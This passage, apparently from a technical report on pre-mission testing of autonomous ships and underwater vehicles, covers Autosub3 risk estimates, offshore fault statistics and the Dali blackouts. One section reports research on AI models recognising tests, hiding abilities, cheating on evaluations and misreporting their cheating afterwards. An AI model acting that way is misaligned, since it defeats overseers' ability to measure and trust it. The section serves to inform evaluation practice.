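All of this assumes that the team knows when the software has changed. Christensen and colleagues used models that ran on their providers' computers. A provider could alter or withdraw such a model while the ship is at sea, with no visible change aboard. The IMO's code says that testing should continue throughout the life of the software, but an owner who isn't told about a change won't know to retest. A fixed copy of the model aboard the ship avoids this problem and keeps working if the data link fails. A component that can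 learn from new data should not do so during a mission, because it too could change without the team knowing.

### AI agents that recognise tests or cheat

Unlike pumps and simple controllers, general AI agents may behave differently because they are being tested. The evidence for this comes from language-model systems doing tasks such as programming and computer security, not from ships.

It is unclear whether any ship in service uses a language model for control. In the closest published case, a model chose a path for the five-metre research boat and an ordinary controller steered along it. Christensen and colleagues believed this was the first use of such a model to handle anomalies on real water. Other research systems only give advice. *Navigation-GPT* (2025), for example, describes a framework in which a language model gives navigation information and recommends ways to avoid collisions.

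#### Recognising a test

In September 2025 the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. As training went on in their experiments, the model more often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test therefore became weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although the increase doesn't show that the model behaved worse outside tests.

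IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains how a model that recognises a test can distort the results in either direction. It might hide a dangerous ability so that it isn't restricted, or appear more honest and cooperative than it would be in use. Testers often look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning. But *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, reports that one recent model behaved as if it recognised a test without showing this in its reasoning. Counts of how often models recognise tests may therefore be too low if they rely on written reasoning.

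#### Cheating and the score

Cheating can change a test result by much more than ordinary measurement error does. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, found this in June 2026 when it used software tasks to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

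METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
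| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The usual method measures how often the model does the job within the rules. It may understate what the model could do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested attempted to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models, and gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for one of them, GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, so AISI thinks that how developers train a model matters as well as its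 ability.

Asking the models afterwards was unreliable because they didn't always acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. AISI found most of the cheating by having another model review complete records of what each model did. It treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may have missed some cases. AISI also reviews records by hand before publishing capability results.

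### What a short check can still do

There is little reason to look for deception in most learned ship components, such as a program that only recognises buoys. A network that turns radar data into rudder orders can't read the test procedure, reach the scoring program or work out why someone is testing it.

A narrow controller may still behave differently in a test simply because the inputs are different, for example because the ship is stationary or the simulated pictures are too clean. If it learned by trial and error, it may also have found a way to score well without doing the job. For example, a controller rewarded only for keeping its distance from other ships could learn to stop whenever one appears. Its safety score would be excellent in any test that didn't include crossing a busy strait.

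The reply is also weaker if the owner adds a language model that plans the voyage or chooses manoeuvres, because the model might be able to tell a departure check from a real voyage, particularly if every check uses the same wording and scenes.

In either case, an hour at the pier is too short to establish that a learned component is safe. Even 20 successes in 20 representative scenes would support a failure rate no better than about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The main evidence has to come from the longer tests of that exact version, and the team can use the hour to confirm that those results still apply:

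- Compare the installed version and settings with those in the test report.
- Replay a few dozen recorded inputs and compare the outputs with the ones saved from the full test. A difference may reveal a bad installation, though a match doesn't show that the outputs are right.
- Look at live pictures from each camera, because recorded inputs can't reveal a dirty lens or a camera that has moved.
- Compare the forecast, route and expected traffic with the written limits.
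- Feed in an unfamiliar scene, and time the alert, the start of the fallback and the operator's takeover.

For a language-model system, the team should also judge success from the ship's instruments and complete logs, not from the model's account. It should decide beforehand that breaking a rule counts as a failure, even if the vessel reaches the right place. The team can also compare the model's behaviour during the check with logs from ordinary supervised voyages. If the model keeps 800 metres from other ships in every test but often passes at 300 metres on ordinary voyages, the owner should rely on the voyage logs and not let the model control the ship until engineers can explain the difference.

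## Fault records and the decision to send a vehicle out

Operators can use logs of earlier voyages to decide whether to send a vehicle out, as well as to check a single controller. In 2009 Britain's National Oceanography Centre in Southampton used a fault log to decide whether to send Autosub3, an uncrewed underwater vehicle weighing 3.6 tonnes, beneath the floating end of Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. Scientists wanted to know how warm water gets under the glacier and melts it.

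A vehicle that breaks down in open water can usually float up and signal its position. Under an ice shelf it can't surface, because the ice is typically 180 metres thick even at the seaward edge. The centre had already lost one vehicle, Autosub2, under another Antarctic ice shelf in February 2005. The inquiry recommended a formal process for managing such risks, according to Griffiths and Trembanis in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*.

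### Setting the limit first

Brito and Griffiths, in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, describe the process the centre adopted. The vehicle's "responsible owner", here the centre's Director, first states the highest probability of loss they will accept. This limit depends on the costs of buying, running and replacing the vehicle. The lead scientist lists the missions and their distances, and the engineers estimate the chance of losing the vehicle on them. The missions go ahead only if the estimate is below the limit. Otherwise the engineers have to reduce the risk, or the scientist has to drop missions.

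Stating the acceptable risk of loss first makes it harder to change once people have seen the estimated risk. The Director accepted a 10 per cent chance of loss for the smallest plan, which had three missions under the ice shelf, and 20 per cent for a plan with six. The larger plan carried more total risk in return for more science, but the risk per under-ice mission was roughly 3.5 per cent in both.

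### Sixty-seven faults

The engineers had a log of 67 faults, 20 of them mechanical, from trials and research cruises between July 2005 and June 2008. In that time Autosub3 covered 2,184 km on 42 missions (the source paper also gives 43), 11 of which had no faults. On average, a fault occurred about every 32 km. The faults ranged from trivial, such as a sonar that stopped recording, to serious, such as a recovery line that came out of its box and jammed the propeller.

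The engineers couldn't estimate the chance of loss directly from the log, because Autosub3 had returned from every mission. All of those missions were also in open water, where many faults are only an inconvenience. So the engineers took the frequency of faults from the log and asked experts how likely each fault would have been to cause the loss of the vehicle in more dangerous waters.

### Asking the experts

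Each expert estimated the probability of losing the vehicle given each fault. They gave separate estimates for open water, coastal water, sea ice and an ice shelf, and rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5.

The papers give different numbers of experts. Brito and Griffiths mention ten independent experts but list eight, and Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, also give eight. According to the full report on the exercise, *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* by Brito, Griffiths and Trembanis (2008), ten independent experts took part. Eight answered the questionnaire behind the risk model and three answered a version with differently worded questions, including one person who answered both.

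The fault counts can also be reconciled. The outside experts judged 63 faults, and three of the centre's own experts judged four more from the last trials. Two faults during the Antarctic campaign bring the total from 67 to the 69 that Brito and Griffiths give elsewhere.

Eight experts estimated the chance that each fault would lead to the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf. Their individual averages ranged from 0.07 to 0.39, and they disagreed even more about single faults. On one mission, the vehicle lost its homing signal and headed off in an uncontrolled direction. Estimates for that fault ranged from 0.01 to 0.9.

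Some of the disagreement came from the wording. Before one mission, the crew had found a loose rudder and sternplane while the vehicle was still on deck, and fixed them. Six experts gave this a risk below 0.01, since the crew had caught it. The other two imagined that nobody had noticed, or that the parts came loose mid-mission. Both readings are defensible, but the first gives the risk with the pre-launch check and the second gives the risk without it. Anyone asking experts about faults found before launch should say which risk they want estimated.

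The organisers had also told the experts that only two vehicles had ever attempted missions under an ice shelf, and that both were lost. This was true and relevant, but it may well have led them to give higher estimates.

#### Two schools of thought

Brito and colleagues combined the answers using an average weighted by each expert's confidence. For the homing fault, this gave 0.48 under an ice shelf and 0.02 in open water. They also tried multiplying the answers together, which gave 0.24 for the same fault under the ice. They rejected that method because a single answer of zero makes the combined result zero, whatever the other experts answered. This would have happened for 35 of the 63 faults in open water.

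They thought a single average would hide a real split among the experts, so they built one model from the optimists and another from the pessimists. For the ice shelf, the optimist model used only two people, whose average answers were 0.07 and 0.20. Another expert also averaged 0.07 but went into the pessimist model, although the report's text describes that person as an optimist. With so few people, moving one of them could change the optimist model's result considerably.

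### The survival curve

The next step was to turn these judgements into the chance of surviving a mission of a given length. The engineers adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to work out what share of patients survive for a given time. In the usual version each patient either dies or doesn't. In the adapted version a fault can count as a partial death:

chance of surviving to distance r = the product, over all faults at shorter distances, of (1 − chance that the fault causes a loss ÷ number of records that reach that distance)

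For example, if 20 records reach 10 km and one has a fault there with a 40 per cent chance of causing a loss, the probability of survival falls to 1 − 0.4 ÷ 20, or 98 per cent. If 10 records reach 30 km and one has a fault there with an 80 per cent chance of causing a loss, that probability is multiplied by 1 − 0.8 ÷ 10, or 0.92, and falls to about 90 per cent.

In the optimist model for the ice shelf, the real curve fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 km and by only about 2 more in the next 70. Three missions with a 90 per cent chance of survival each have a 73 per cent chance of all succeeding, which leaves a 27 per cent chance of loss. That is close to the 26 per cent that Brito and Griffiths give for the smallest plan. The estimates for all four plans were far above the Director's limits:

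| Missions under the ice shelf | Limit | Optimists' estimate | Pessimists' estimate | Monitoring distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of 60 km, no sea ice in front | 10% | 26% | 56% | 28 km |
| Three of 60 km, each with 60 km of sea ice to cross | 17% | 40% | 81% | 33 km |
| Three of 60 km and three of 120 km, no sea ice | 20% | 53% | 86% | 43 km |
| Three of 60 km and three of 120 km, each with 60 km of sea ice to cross | 23% | 64% | 96% | 48 km |

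(Each plan also included three preliminary missions in open water or under sea ice.)

### How far to watch the vehicle

The last column shows how the engineers lowered the estimates. Most of the risk came early, so they could run the vehicle in open water first, where they could still recover it, and send it under the ice only if nothing went wrong. The distance the vehicle covers during this observed run is called the monitoring distance.

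If the optimists' curve gives a 90 per cent chance of surviving 30 km and an 88 per cent chance of surviving 100 km, a vehicle that has already run 30 km without trouble has a 98 per cent chance (0.88 ÷ 0.90) of surviving the next 70 km. The engineers replaced the stepped curve with a smooth Weibull curve for this calculation, because extra monitoring appears to bring no benefit where the stepped curve is flat.

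At Autosub3's speed of 1.7 metres a second, 28 km takes about four and a half hours and 48 km nearly eight. Monitoring for 48 km would have reduced the smallest plan's estimated risk further, to about 4 per cent, but Brito and colleagues considered the extra ship time unnecessary because the limit was 10 per cent.

The engineers chose these distances to make the estimates equal the Director's limits, so the match isn't independent evidence that the risk was acceptable. They also used only the optimist model, assumed that the vehicle would first complete ten clean runs of 5 km, and deleted the faults recorded on mission 402, when an actuator flooded, on the grounds that they had understood and fixed them. The monitoring distance depended heavily on who judged the faults. Griffiths, judging them alone, had earlier arrived at 25 km, about half the distance required by the outside experts' judgements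 for the most demanding plan.

### A new part that failed

Autosub3's mission 415, during trials off Norway in 2007, shows the danger of assuming that a repair has worked. Checks before the dive found that the rudder's actuator, the motor unit that turns it, was producing less torque than it should. The team replaced the actuator with the first of a new design to go to sea. Autosub3 then spent most of the mission circling at depth. The new actuator had overheated, its wires had melted and its motor had seized.

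The investigation found that someone had set the current limit to 3 amps instead of 0.3, but this didn't explain why the motor drew so much current. The motor may have been damaged in testing, when it stalled against its end stop. The investigation also found that the wires weren't rated for high temperatures and that tape over them held the heat in. The optimists estimated a 41 per cent chance that the same fault would cause the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf.

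The check correctly identified the old actuator as weak, but replacing it introduced a new fault, as in the earlier calculation where an extra check can introduce a fault. The new actuator would probably have passed a quick test of rudder movement, because overheating takes time. The team could have caught the wrong current limit by comparing the setting with the specification. To find the overheating, they would have needed to run the rudder under load for an hour or more, somewhere they could recover the vehicle.

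### The collision on mission 431

When the ship reached Pine Island Bay in January 2009, the bay was unusually free of sea ice, so the team began with the smallest plan. After a test run, missions 428, 429 and 430 each travelled 30 km in under the ice and 30 km back out, and all three collected good data.

Mission 431 was supposed to travel 60 km in under the ice. At 55 km, the collision avoidance failed and the vehicle hit the ice hard. The impact damaged its nose, the plumbing of a water sensor and a connector for its acoustic link, but the vehicle returned to open water on its own. The mission had also found a ridge about 300 metres high on the seabed, and the scientists wanted two more missions of about 100 km each under the ice to map it.

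The parts were easy to replace, but it was harder to decide whether to go on. Three of the centre's own experts judged that the collision had a 58 per cent chance of losing the vehicle. The team added it to the model, along with a minor fault from mission 429 and the missions without faults, and fitted a new curve:

chance of surviving r km = e^(−(r ÷ 3,055)^0.5716)

The risk per kilometre falls as the vehicle travels further, because the exponent, 0.5716, is less than 1. Brito and Griffiths estimated that, after 48 km of monitoring, the risk was about 5 per cent for each of the two missions and 9 per cent for both together.

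The 5 per cent figure looks too low. The formula gives it only if the 48 km counts as part of the 100 km, leaving 52 km of unmonitored running. If the vehicle runs 48 km in the open and then 100 km under the ice, the same curve gives about 8 per cent for one mission and 15 per cent for two. The distances chosen before the campaign may have the same weakness.

The curve also shows how quickly the benefit of monitoring shrinks. Without any, the risk over the next 100 km is about 13 per cent:

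| Distance already run without trouble | Time at 1.7 m/s | Chance of loss over the next 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 0 hours | 13.2% |
| 10 km | 1.6 hours | 10.6% |
| 25 km | 4.1 hours | 9.2% |
| 48 km | 7.8 hours | 8.1% |
| 100 km | 16.3 hours | 6.7% |

The first 10 km reduces the risk by more than the last 52 km does.

A cruder calculation gives an even higher risk. By the estimates of the centre's own experts, the faults on the four missions under the ice amounted to 0.59 expected losses, or about 15 per cent a mission. However, four missions are very few, and the team had changed the plan. On the next mission, the vehicle would turn at a fixed point instead of approaching the place where the ice meets the seabed, and would turn earlier if the water became too shallow. A lower estimate was therefore reasonable, though the survival curve doesn't account for the new plan.

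The Director authorised both missions. The estimated risk of 5 per cent exceeded the original limit of about 3.5 per cent per mission, but the ridge had made the missions more valuable. After a clean test run of 27 km, missions 433 and 434 both succeeded. By then, Autosub3 had covered 510 km under the ice shelf.

The success doesn't show that the estimates were right, since even with a true risk of 50 per cent, the vehicle would have come home from half of such campaigns. The collision is more informative, because the process could hardly have predicted that kind of failure. All 67 faults in the log came from open water. The experts adjusted the consequences of those faults for an ice shelf, but the log contained no faults that only an ice shelf could cause. Monitoring had the same gap, because open water has no ice to test collision avoidance.

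A trial run near a USV's home port would also miss faults that only ocean waves bring out. Before an ocean crossing, the owner would have to look for those faults in a simulator or in the records of ships that have made the crossing.

### Were the pessimists right?

Brito and Chang (2018), in *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk*, report that the optimist model informed the decisions to send Autosub3 to Antarctica in 2009 and 2013. To test whether relying on the model was wise, they used forecasts for Nereid-UI, an under-ice exploration vehicle that can work on its own or connected to an optical fibre.

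In 2012, before Nereid-UI had any operating record, five experts judged 113 ways it could fail. Fault trees combined their answers into an estimate of the chance of losing the vehicle on a 20-hour transit under ice. The optimists' answers gave 55 per cent and the pessimists' 91 per cent. Assuming a constant failure rate, Brito and Chang converted these into the chance of surviving a five-hour mission, which was 82 per cent for the optimists and 55 per cent for the pessimists. Over 16 missions, that means about 13 and 9 successes respectively.

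Nereid-UI later made 16 dives, 15 of which Brito and Chang count as successes. They still concluded that the pessimists had done better, and that early missions in extreme environments should rely on the pessimist model.

This conclusion rests on a mistake. Brito and Chang calculated a 0.38 chance of exactly 15 successes in 16 dives, assuming each dive has a 15 in 16 chance of success. They then multiplied 0.38 by 16 and treated the answer, 6, as the observed number of successes, which was actually 15. The pessimists seemed more accurate because 6 is closer to their 9 than to the optimists' 13. Fifteen or more successes would happen about 19 per cent of the time if the optimists were right, but about once in 1,000 if the pessimists were.

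The record is still only weak evidence for the optimists. The dives lasted about 55 hours in total, not the 80 used in the comparison. Four were half-hour practice runs for launching and recovering the vehicle, and only one lasted more than 10 hours. The single failure seems to have been a dive that ended immediately because of a wrong software setting, and the vehicle dived again a few months later. Over 55 hours under ice, the optimists' forecast rate implies about two losses and the pessimists' rate implies six or seven. No losses occurred, but short and partly sheltered dives are easier than the transit the experts had in mind.

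The person who signs the go/no-go decision should see both estimates. If a mission is acceptable only in the optimists' model, that person should ask what worries the pessimists, because it is sometimes a fault that the team can test for.

### New conditions and new vehicles

Eight people gave 1,863 judgements about 63 faults in four environments, and repeating that exercise whenever the ice is thicker than expected would be laborious. In *A Bayesian approach for predicting risk of autonomous underwater vehicle loss*, Brito and Griffiths (2016) proposed adjusting the existing judgements with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors in which each link has a table of probabilities.

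For missions under sea ice, the experts had assumed a single case, with ice up to 2 metres thick covering half the sea and a support ship that can break 2-metre ice at 2 knots. In the network, ice thickness and cover affect both the vehicle's exposure to harm and the speed at which the ship can reach it, which also depends on the ship's ice class. These factors raise or lower the chance that each fault leads to a loss, and the adjusted chances are used in the survival curve. The risk approaches the experts' figure for open water when there is little ice, and moves towards their figure for an ice shelf when the ice is thick and nearly continuous.

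The same idea would suit a USV, where the important factors might be sea state and distance to the nearest tug. But Brito and Griffiths also rely on experts to fill in the probability tables, so the network applies the experts' judgements to more cases without making those judgements more accurate.

A new vehicle has no fault log to adjust. In *A fuzzy-based risk assessment framework for autonomous underwater vehicle under-ice missions*, Loh, Brito and colleagues (2019) start instead from expert knowledge of similar vehicles and a risk matrix, which is a grid of likelihood against severity. They use fuzzy logic, so a risk near the boundary between two categories can be partly "moderate" and partly "high". They applied the method to an upcoming mission under Antarctic ice and tested how the result responded to changes in the inputs. This shows that the method is usable, but checking whether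 its estimates are right would require a record of missions and losses. A navy could use a similar method for the first ship of a class and switch to the ship's own fault log once it has one.

### What fails on ships that hold position

Offshore vessels with dynamic positioning provide a much larger fault record. These vessels are already tested strictly, so most of the faults they report were either missed in testing or developed later. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), a trade body, collects the reports, and its *News in brief from the DP Committee* (2025) counts 227 for part of that year. Of these, 67 were incidents, meaning that the vessel lost position or heading, and the rest were less serious.

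IMCA records both the main cause, which is roughly the system that let the vessel down, and the secondary cause, which is what triggered the event:

| Cause | Main cause | Secondary cause |
|---|---|---|
| Thrusters and propulsion | 60 | 8 |
| Power | 44 | 14 |
| Computer | 33 | 23 |
| Position references | 30 | 5 |
| Electrical | 16 | 45 |
| Human | 12 | 35 |
| Sensors | 9 | 7 |
| Environmental | 8 | 13 |
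| External factors | 6 | 12 |
| Mechanical | 4 | 28 |

(The main causes add up to 222, so a few reports are missing from that column. Only 190 have a secondary cause.)

The difference between an event's main cause and its trigger matters when writing a checklist. Thrusters and propulsion were the main cause of 27 per cent of the events with a recorded cause, but very rarely the trigger. Electrical, human and mechanical problems triggered more than half of the events for which IMCA lists a secondary cause. For example, a worn relay might cut the power to a healthy thruster. The thruster would pass a test on the day, and only checking the relay, or what happens when it opens, would find the weakness.

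Thrusters also led the list in 2014, accounting for 36 per cent of incidents, followed by computers at 18 per cent, according to Offshore Engineer's *DP incidents still under-reported*. Their share seems to have fallen since then, but the two years aren't strictly comparable because the 2025 figures include minor events.

The total number of reports is even harder to interpret. IMCA received 71 for 2014. IMCA's *Event analysis reveals common causes of DP failure* (2024) gives 177 for 2023, from 133 vessels. For 2024 IMCA received 217, a record at the time. The rise probably came from more companies sending in reports and including smaller events, since the vessels almost certainly didn't become three times less reliable.

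The share of reports in which a vessel actually lost position also depends on what companies report. If they stop sending in minor events, the share rises even if no more vessels lose position than before. IMCA's *News in Brief from the DP Committee* (2024) calls the rise in this share since 2019 a "concerning trend", although the share dipped in 2022 and was lower again in the first nine months or so of 2024.

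### What fault logs leave out

Nearly all of these figures are given without the number of hours or voyages they cover. Of the 2025 reports, 192 came from vessels running with their switchboards separated and 27 from vessels with them connected. Separation is supposed to be safer, and the counts don't contradict this, because most vessels may have been running that way. To compare the two, IMCA would need to know how many hours vessels spent in each arrangement.

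A change in how incidents are counted can look like a change in safety. The *Marine Incident Annual Report 2025* (2026) from AMSA, Australia's maritime regulator, excludes about 1,272 defect reports that would have counted as marine incidents in earlier years. Someone who compared the yearly totals without knowing this might think that ships had become much more reliable.

Harder testing also produces longer fault logs. The newer Autosub3 averaged about seven times as many faults per mission as Autosub2 (1.6 against 0.23), but only about 30 per cent more per kilometre, because its missions were about five times as long. Most of its campaigns were also meant to expose weaknesses. If a shipowner rewards crews for short fault lists, they will probably record fewer of the faults they find.

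The worst faults may be missing from a fault log, because when a vehicle never returns, the evidence is lost with it. Autosub3's log contains only faults the vehicle survived. If a risk estimate would otherwise rely on the log alone, it should also include the likely causes of losses among similar vehicles, even where the evidence is thin.

One fault can also produce several log entries. On mission 402, Autosub3's propeller gradually slowed during a dive, and engineers found that the insulation in its motor was breaking down. The log has separate entries for the same loss of speed on missions 403 and 404. It is better to keep all three entries and link them, because counting three independent faults exaggerates how many things were wrong, while merging them into one hides that the vehicle sailed twice more with the problem.

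The recorded cause may also be wrong at first. Mission 384 ended early because of a failure in the vehicle's internal network. Tests showed much later that the wiring had badly made joints throughout. By then, the network had failed on at least two more missions. If someone had closed the first entry as a one-off network failure, nobody would have had a reason to look at the wiring. An entry whose cause is a guess should therefore stay open, and the team preparing the next mission should read the open entries first.

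## Accident investigations

Fault logs lose some of their most important entries when a vehicle doesn't come back, but accident investigators can recover some of that evidence. They have months to look for a cause, and they can take equipment apart and ask everyone involved what they knew and whom they told. On the container ship *Dali*, they found one fault that nobody aboard could reasonably have noticed and another that the engineers had tolerated for months.

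### The *Dali*'s four blackouts

The containership *Dali* left its berth in Baltimore shortly after midnight on 26 March 2024, lost electrical power and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six highway workers. *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes two blackouts in port on 25 March and two more on the way out.

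The ship's generators feed a high-voltage system. A transformer then lowers the voltage for the lights, the steering pumps, the main engine's cooling pumps and much else. The ship has two of these transformers, each with a circuit breaker on either side, and one is enough to run the low-voltage system.

| Blackout | What lost power | Cause | How power came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March, in port | Whole ship | During maintenance, a crew member closed the exhaust damper of the only running generator by mistake, and its engine stalled | A standby generator started, and the electrician connected the other transformer |
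| 25 March, about five minutes later | Whole ship | The pump supplying fuel to the standby generator had stopped in the earlier blackout and could not restart by itself | The crew reopened the damper, and the original generator restarted |
| 26 March, 01:25:00 | Low-voltage system | A loose control wire opened a transformer breaker | The electrician closed the breakers by hand after 58 seconds |
| 26 March, 01:27:04 | High- and low-voltage systems | The same fuel pump had stopped at 01:25, and the two running generators ran short of fuel | Another generator took over within 3 seconds, and the electrician connected the other transformer after 32 |

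The ship hit the bridge at 01:29:09.

The crew had done the usual checks. They tested the steering gear at 23:22 and logged the result as "satisfactory", and the bridge and engine room teams each completed a departure checklist. When the senior pilot asked about the ship's condition, the master said it was in good working order. The NTSB's account of that conversation doesn't mention the day's blackouts.

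The log entry for the steering was probably correct, since the steering gear worked whenever it had power. The NTSB also found that the in-port blackouts had not affected the ship's ability to sail. A closed damper and a stopped pump had caused them, rather than broken equipment, and the crew had fixed both.

The damper mistake had a lasting effect because the electrician, while restoring power, switched from the transformer that had been running for months to one that had been idle for at least seven months. The loose wire was in the control circuit of the idle transformer's breaker. If he had reconnected the first transformer instead, the wire would probably not have blacked out the ship that night. He had no reason to suspect the wire, since switching transformers was common practice and the power came back on.

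Autosub3's team had a similar experience when it replaced a weak rudder actuator with one that then burned out. After a recovery or repair, it is worth listing the equipment newly in use, because the ship's recent good record doesn't cover it.

### One loose wire among thousands

The faulty wire ended in a metal tip that should have slid into a spring clamp. When the shipyard built the switchboard, someone fitted the wire's label sleeve too far down, which made the end too thick to go all the way in. The tip apparently rested against the face of the closed clamp, where it could carry current until vibration or the ship's movement broke the contact.

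This wire supplied the voltage that held the breaker closed. Losing the voltage had the same effect as an operator opening the breaker on purpose, so the monitoring system detected nothing abnormal and gave no warning.

The crew had also inspected the switchboard on 23 March, three days before the accident, and reported no abnormalities. *Dali*'s operating company, Synergy, required this inspection every six months. Under the instructions, the crew had to look for loose screws and nuts and check the condition of crimped terminals. The instructions didn't explain how to check a terminal or require the crew to check every control wire.

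The ship has thousands of these connections, so checking them all would have been a large job. The NTSB pointed out that the crew would have to switch systems off to do it safely, and that repeatedly handling small, delicate wires could make connections fail. The earlier calculation of when an extra check is worth its delay involves the same trade-off, but for a single check instead of thousands.

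The investigators took four weeks to find the wire, even with the builder's engineers working alongside them. On 1 April the breaker wouldn't close. On 10 April it worked several times and then tripped, which the builder attributed to a false alarm caused by repeated switching. The team left the transformer connected to see whether the blackout would recur, and it recurred two days later.

On 24 April the engineers connected instruments to record the electrical conditions and ran various machines to change the load, but found nothing wrong. The breaker opened again on 29 April. This time the recordings suggested that the fault lay upstream of the transformer, and a wire-by-wire check revealed the loose connection. When the team later pulled the wire out deliberately, the low-voltage system lost power immediately.

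These dates allow a rough estimate of how long a test would have needed to run. With the suspect transformer connected, the fault appeared within about a day on the accident voyage, then after about two days, then after about five. That is three failures in about eight days. At a constant rate, a test of a given length would have caught the fault with these probabilities:

| Length of test on that transformer | Chance of seeing the fault |
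|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% |
| 24 hours | 31% |
| 7 days | 93% |

Three failures are too few for a firm estimate of the failure rate, which may well change when the ship is under way and vibrating. But an ordinary departure test would almost certainly have missed the fault.

The NTSB concluded that an infrared camera might have found the poorly connected wire. A poor contact squeezes the current through a small area, which gets hotter than a good connection, and a camera can detect this without anyone touching the wires. The camera shows excess heat only while current is flowing, so a survey done while that circuit carried no current would have missed the wire.

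### A fuel pump that nobody signed for

The crew had known about the fuel pump for much longer. It was a flushing pump, meant for cleaning fuel pipes during maintenance. The generators had proper supply pumps, which had back-ups and restarted automatically after a blackout. The flushing pump had no back-up, and to restart it someone had to go down two decks from the engine control room in near darkness with a flashlight.

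The crew had nevertheless used it to feed two of the four generators for at least seven months. Two successive chief engineers inherited this arrangement and kept it. The first told investigators that the proper pumps and pipes contained old fuel, possibly with biological growth that could contaminate the rest of the system. Cleaning them would have taken a few days, and he said he was too busy.

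He hadn't hidden the arrangement. In January 2024 he wrote to the company's fuel suppliers ashore that the proper pumps were "isolated" and the generators "permanently kept" on the flushing pump's line, and he copied Synergy's technical manager for the ship. Company inspectors spent at least a week aboard twice a year. Their reports from August 2023 and February 2024 contain photographs of the flushing pump, and one shows its gauges registering pressure. The proper pumps were on the inspection list, but the inspectors didn't note in any of the last four reports whether they were working.

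The technical manager told investigators he hadn't known about the arrangement. Another manager, when asked whether it was acceptable, said no, because there was only one pump. Nobody had asked earlier because the engineers treated using the pump as the normal way to run the ship. An accepted defect requires a named person who allows the mission to proceed, and here there was no such person.

The in-port blackouts were in effect an unplanned test of how the ship recovers from a loss of power, and they gave the crew one more chance to notice the problem with the flushing pump. The standby generator stopped after five minutes because the pump hadn't restarted. Some hours later the *Dali* sailed with the same pump feeding both running generators.

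The NTSB called the crew's use of the pump inappropriate and the company's oversight inadequate. But it did not find that the pump caused the blackout at 01:25, and it did not include the pump in its statement of probable cause. The main engine had already been off for nearly two minutes when the generators ran short of fuel. Using the proper pumps might therefore not have saved the bridge, though it would have spared the engineers a second blackout and a trip downstairs while trying to recover.

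### Recovering from a fault that nobody found

A loose wire can go unnoticed despite every reasonable check, so the next best protection is a ship that recovers quickly when a wire comes loose. Several settings made the *Dali*'s recovery slower than necessary.

The transformer breakers were in manual mode, and the electrician needed 58 seconds to switch to the other transformer. In automatic mode, it would have taken over within 10 seconds. At 8.9 knots, the ship travelled about 265 metres in 58 seconds; in 10 seconds it would have travelled about 45 metres. Its bow was about 975 metres from the bridge when the lights went out. Neither regulations nor company guidance specified which mode to use.

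The main engine was set to shut down if its cooling water lost pressure, and it did so 8 seconds after the blackout. Someone on the bridge could have cancelled the shutdown by pressing a button within 6 seconds of its alarm, but many other alarms were sounding, and the NTSB considered it unrealistic to expect anyone to do so. The setting complied with classification rules when the shipyard built the ship.

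The emergency generator took 70 seconds to connect, although international rules allow at most 45. A switch that detects whether the generator's radiator damper is open did not signal "open" in time, and investigators couldn't determine why.

Automatic breakers alone might not have kept the engine running, because power could still have taken 10 seconds to return and the engine stopped after 8 seconds. The NTSB found that without the automatic shutdown, the engine would have kept running slowly until it ran out of fuel or the second blackout occurred. The flushing pump caused that blackout about two minutes after the first. A checklist that considered the shutdown setting and the pump separately would not have revealed this connection.

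A deliberate blackout at the pier would have revealed these problems together. In such a test, the crew keep the ship securely moored with the main engine turning slowly, open the transformer breaker, and time what stops, what restarts and what needs manual action. They would have seen the problems with the manual breakers, the engine shutdown and, after a few minutes, the fuel pump. The blackout test would not have found the loose wire, but it might also have revealed the slow emergency generator, which the US departure test can miss because it checks for steady temperatures and pressures once the generator is running.

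It would also have revealed a weakness in the voyage data recorder, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box. Three seconds after the 01:25 blackout, the recorder stopped saving speed, heading and other sensor data, and resumed only when the electrician restored power. Its battery kept the bridge microphones recording, but nothing required backup power for the sensor data. Investigators filled part of the gap with the position reports the ship automatically broadcasts to other vessels.

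A technician aboard the *Dali* couldn't download the full 30 days of recordings, even with the manufacturer's help, so the NTSB took the memory to a facility in Texas. The 21 crew members and two pilots could also explain what had happened, but an uncrewed ship has no witnesses aboard. A shore team should therefore cut the ship's power at the pier, then download the log and see what is missing.

### USS *Gettysburg* and the blank reply

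On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles over the Red Sea at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters from the carrier it was accompanying, *Harry S. Truman*. One missile brought down a fighter, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other deactivated before it reached the second jet.

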